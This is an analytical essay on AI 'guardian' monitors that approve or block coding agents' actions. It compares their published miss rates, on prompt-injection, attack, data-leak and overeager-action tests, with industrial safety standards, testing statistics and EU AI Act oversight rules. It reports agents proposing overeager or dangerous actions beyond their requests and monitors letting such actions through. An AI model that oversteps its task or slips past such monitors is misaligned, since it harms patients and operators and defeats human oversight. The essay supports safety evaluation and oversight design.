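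A miss rate counts a lost cache the same as a lost patient database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem when they scored agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They calculated risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and they kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. A hospital would likewise need a separate miss rate for the worst kinds of action.

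### The standard for industrial safety systems

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants already have numerical targets for reliability. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that rarely has to act, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed, which is the closest equivalent to a guardian's miss rate. The standard's publisher, IEC (2022), gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety system that reduces the risk 80-fold, within the SIL 1 range, would lower that to one death about every 800 years.

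| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Miss rates published for auto mode and Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Below SIL 1 | 10% or more | Auto mode: 70% on deliberately vague requests, 17% on real overeager actions, 11% in the tester study |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | Auto-review: 9.7% on synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode: 7% on Apollo Research's attacks, 5.7% on synthetic data leaks |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Auto-review: 0.7% on three types of synthetic prompt injection |
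| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | – |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | – |

The better figures come from synthetic tests. On mistakes that agents made in real work, auto mode falls short of even the lowest level.

The comparison also makes guardians look closer to the standard than they are. According to HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, these limits apply only to systems that have to act no more than once a year. In the example of 1,000 reviewed actions a day, the guardian would face about 36 dangerous actions a year. For systems that must act more than once a year, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 allows at most one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. A guardian with a 17% miss rate would miss about six dangerous actions a year, roughly 70 times the limit. To reach SIL 1, it would need a miss rate of about 0.24%, or an agent that proposed far fewer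 dangerous actions.

A guardian with a low enough miss rate would not automatically qualify for a SIL, because the standard also governs how people specify, develop, test and modify a system. IEC says that systematic failures, such as software errors and missing requirements, were the main reason for introducing the levels. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% of the primary causes were in the specification. Guardians have a similar weakness, since many of their misses involve rules that nobody had stated.

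It is unclear whether a guardian based on a language model could qualify. The draft third edition of the standard divides AI software into classes according to how well existing safety methods can handle it. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft covers class I software, and class II software only if it also meets the requirements of a second document. The draft does not cover class III software, which is the hardest to assess. A large general-purpose model would probably be in class III, though the draft's scope doesn't mention such models. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which still lists it as in development.

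### How much testing a claim needs

If a guardian's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n dangerous test actions is (1 − m)^n. For a miss rate of 0.1% and 3,000 actions, this is about 5%. A guardian that catches all 3,000 therefore supports a claim that its miss rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the amount of testing for other claims:

| Claimed miss rate | Dangerous actions needed, with no misses |
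|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. In Anthropic's data, auto mode missed 9 of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The low end is just within the SIL 1 limit of 10%, and the high end is three times that limit.

Finding the test cases is difficult. If 1 in 10,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, collecting 3,000 real ones takes about 30 million reviewed actions, or 82 years at 1,000 a day. Random sampling doesn't help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testers can deliberately include more of the rare cases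 and correct for that in the results, but they still have to find or invent those cases.

Measuring a guardian's miss rate also requires knowing the right answer for each case. The person who checked Ji and colleagues' labels disagreed with 12% of the labels in a sample. With that much disagreement, nobody could tell a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 itself states that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

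A guardian's target is far more modest, and testers can replay cases quickly. At two seconds per verdict, 3,000 cases take less than two hours, so testing a claim of 0.1% is feasible if the cases exist.

Two guardians that each miss 1% have a joint miss rate of 0.01% only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli show that for very reliable systems, testers could confirm independence only by measuring the joint failures directly. For the two guardians, that again means about 30,000 cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

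### Why results do not carry over

All these calculations assume that the test cases are representative of the guardian's real work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

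Guardians vary in the same way. Auto mode's miss rate, for example, was 17% in one test and 70% in another. A test on code branches and cloud jobs is therefore weak evidence of how well a guardian would check changes to medication records or grid settings. The hospital would have to build its own test set, with help from people who know which changes are dangerous there.

It would also have to repeat the test after every significant update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the potential loss of reliability has no upper limit. Anthropic has changed auto mode since March, so the 17% applies to an earlier version. The newer one may well be better, but we can't tell by how much from the old test.

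Even a perfect record is only limited evidence of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that software has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, a guardian that had caught 1,000 dangerous actions in a row would have about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 1,000.

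### Whether guardians are ready

The case against relying on a guardian in a high-stakes system has four premises:

1. One missed action can do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. An agent that works there long enough will propose dangerous actions.
3. A guardian with the published miss rates will let some of them through.
4. Nobody has shown that the miss rate is low enough on that system's own work.

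The first premise depends on what the agent has access to, so it is true of an agent that can change drug doses but not of one that only drafts staff schedules. The second is well supported, although better agents should propose dangerous actions less often. That improvement may be slow. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy, though their overall reliability score leaves out safety violations.

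Both companies' own tests support the third premise. Under the fourth, a guardian might still do better in a hospital than on coding work, perhaps because the hospital has clear written rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that a single sentence about scope sharply reduced the number of misses. But the hospital would need evidence of this before it relied on the guardian, because a mistake could harm patients.

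The best reply is that a guardian should be compared with the people who already make these decisions, and who get tired, rather than with a perfect checker. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety, where another group had called AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI system independently notices 70%, only 6% get past both. If the person is exhausted and notices half, 15% get past both, compared with 50% for the person alone. An imperfect check can therefore add a lot of safety. Anthropic's tester study also supports this reply, since people in it missed far more dangerous commands than auto mode did.

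The reply is right that tired people click through prompts, but that doesn't justify leaving the decision to a guardian. Radpour's figures describe an AI system working alongside a person who still checks actions. Auto mode replaces that person for most actions, so no person is there to catch what it misses. The figures also assume that the person and the AI system make errors independently, and Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to a mistaken AI system.

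In a well-run control room, a guardian should be compared with trained operators, not with the tired tester. According to HSE, the usual assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly 1 in 10 times when needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. These are planning assumptions about responding to alarms, not measurements of people reading commands. Still, they suggest that auto mode, at 11% to 17%, is roughly as good as an ordinary trained operator and much worse than the best ones. A guardian would probably make a hospital safer if an overworked administrator currently approves everything, but could make it less safe if it replaced trained staff who review a few well-presented decisions.

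The companies that sell these guardians largely agree. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. It added that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, despite the favorable tester study, Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They describe it as a compromise that trades the predictability of traditional security systems for more flexible judgment. These warnings carry some weight because both companies have a commercial interest in wider use.

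### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. A guardian is not a natural person, so it can't take over this role. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

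However, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can build some of the measures into the system, which could include a guardian. The Act is most naturally read as allowing a guardian to handle routine actions if a trained person monitors the system and can step in. A system in which only the guardian monitors the agent would not satisfy Article 14.

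The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity and AI that prioritizes emergency patients. An agent that tidies a hospital's code repositories would probably not count as high-risk. A guardian that protects grid controls might itself be a safety component, and would then need its own human oversight.

Regulators and courts have not yet settled such questions. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including these two, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

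### Dividing the work between safeguards

A hospital or grid operator could still use a guardian as one of several safeguards. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three designs from a draft technical report on AI in safety systems. A simple back-up without AI can take over when something looks unsafe. A supervisor can restrict the AI system to a set of safe actions. If neither is possible, several AI systems can vote. The first two designs suit AI agents better than voting does, because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

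HSE likewise favors simple technology over complex, and requires protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the controls they protect. One example is an interlock, which prevents a dangerous control action no matter who requests it. An interlock on a high-voltage switch works even if the agent, the guardian and the engineer all make the same mistake.

The work could be divided like this:

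| Action | Main safeguard | The guardian's job |
|---|---|---|
| Change a drug dose or operate a high-voltage switch | The agent has no credential for it. A clinician or control engineer acts, within limits that the equipment enforces | Block attempts to gain access |
| Change patient records or live grid settings | A trained person approves each change, and a recent copy exists where the agent can't reach it | Check the change against the request first and point out discrepancies |
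| Send data outside the organization | The network allows only listed destinations | Check that the data suits the recipient |
| Restart a non-critical service or edit a test system | Narrow credentials and a limit on repeated attempts | Decide alone |

Narrowing an agent's credentials can reduce risk more than improving the guardian. Suppose narrow credentials make 95 of the 100 dangerous actions in the first example impossible. A guardian with a 17% miss rate would then let through an average of 0.85 of the remaining five. Without the narrow credentials, the guardian would need a miss rate of 0.85% to let through as few. The benefit could be smaller if the remaining five were the hardest to recognize.

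The type of action, not the guardian's verdict, should determine which actions a person reviews. If staff reviewed every block, they would see mostly false alarms and would never see the actions that the guardian had wrongly allowed. Sending them a short, fixed list of action types, such as all changes to live grid settings, avoids both problems. HSE's guidance on alarms is a good model for presenting these decisions. Each alarm that safety depends on should have a clear written response that the operator has practiced, and anything that doesn't deserve attention should not raise an alarm.

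Blocking can also be dangerous in these settings. If a ward's monitoring screens have gone dark, wrongly blocking the command that would restore them prolongs the outage. Egawa and Mariani note that the back-up can be as simple as doing nothing, but this works only where inaction is safe. For urgent tasks, the hospital needs a procedure that staff can carry out without the agent or the guardian.

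The operator can give the guardian more responsibility as evidence accumulates. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another, and always keeping a minimum of human approval. For example, a hospital might let the guardian decide alone whether to allow restarts of its booking system once the guardian has caught all 300 dangerous restarts in a representative test. That result would support a miss rate below 1% for those restarts, but the hospital would need a separate test before letting the guardian decide on changes to patient records.
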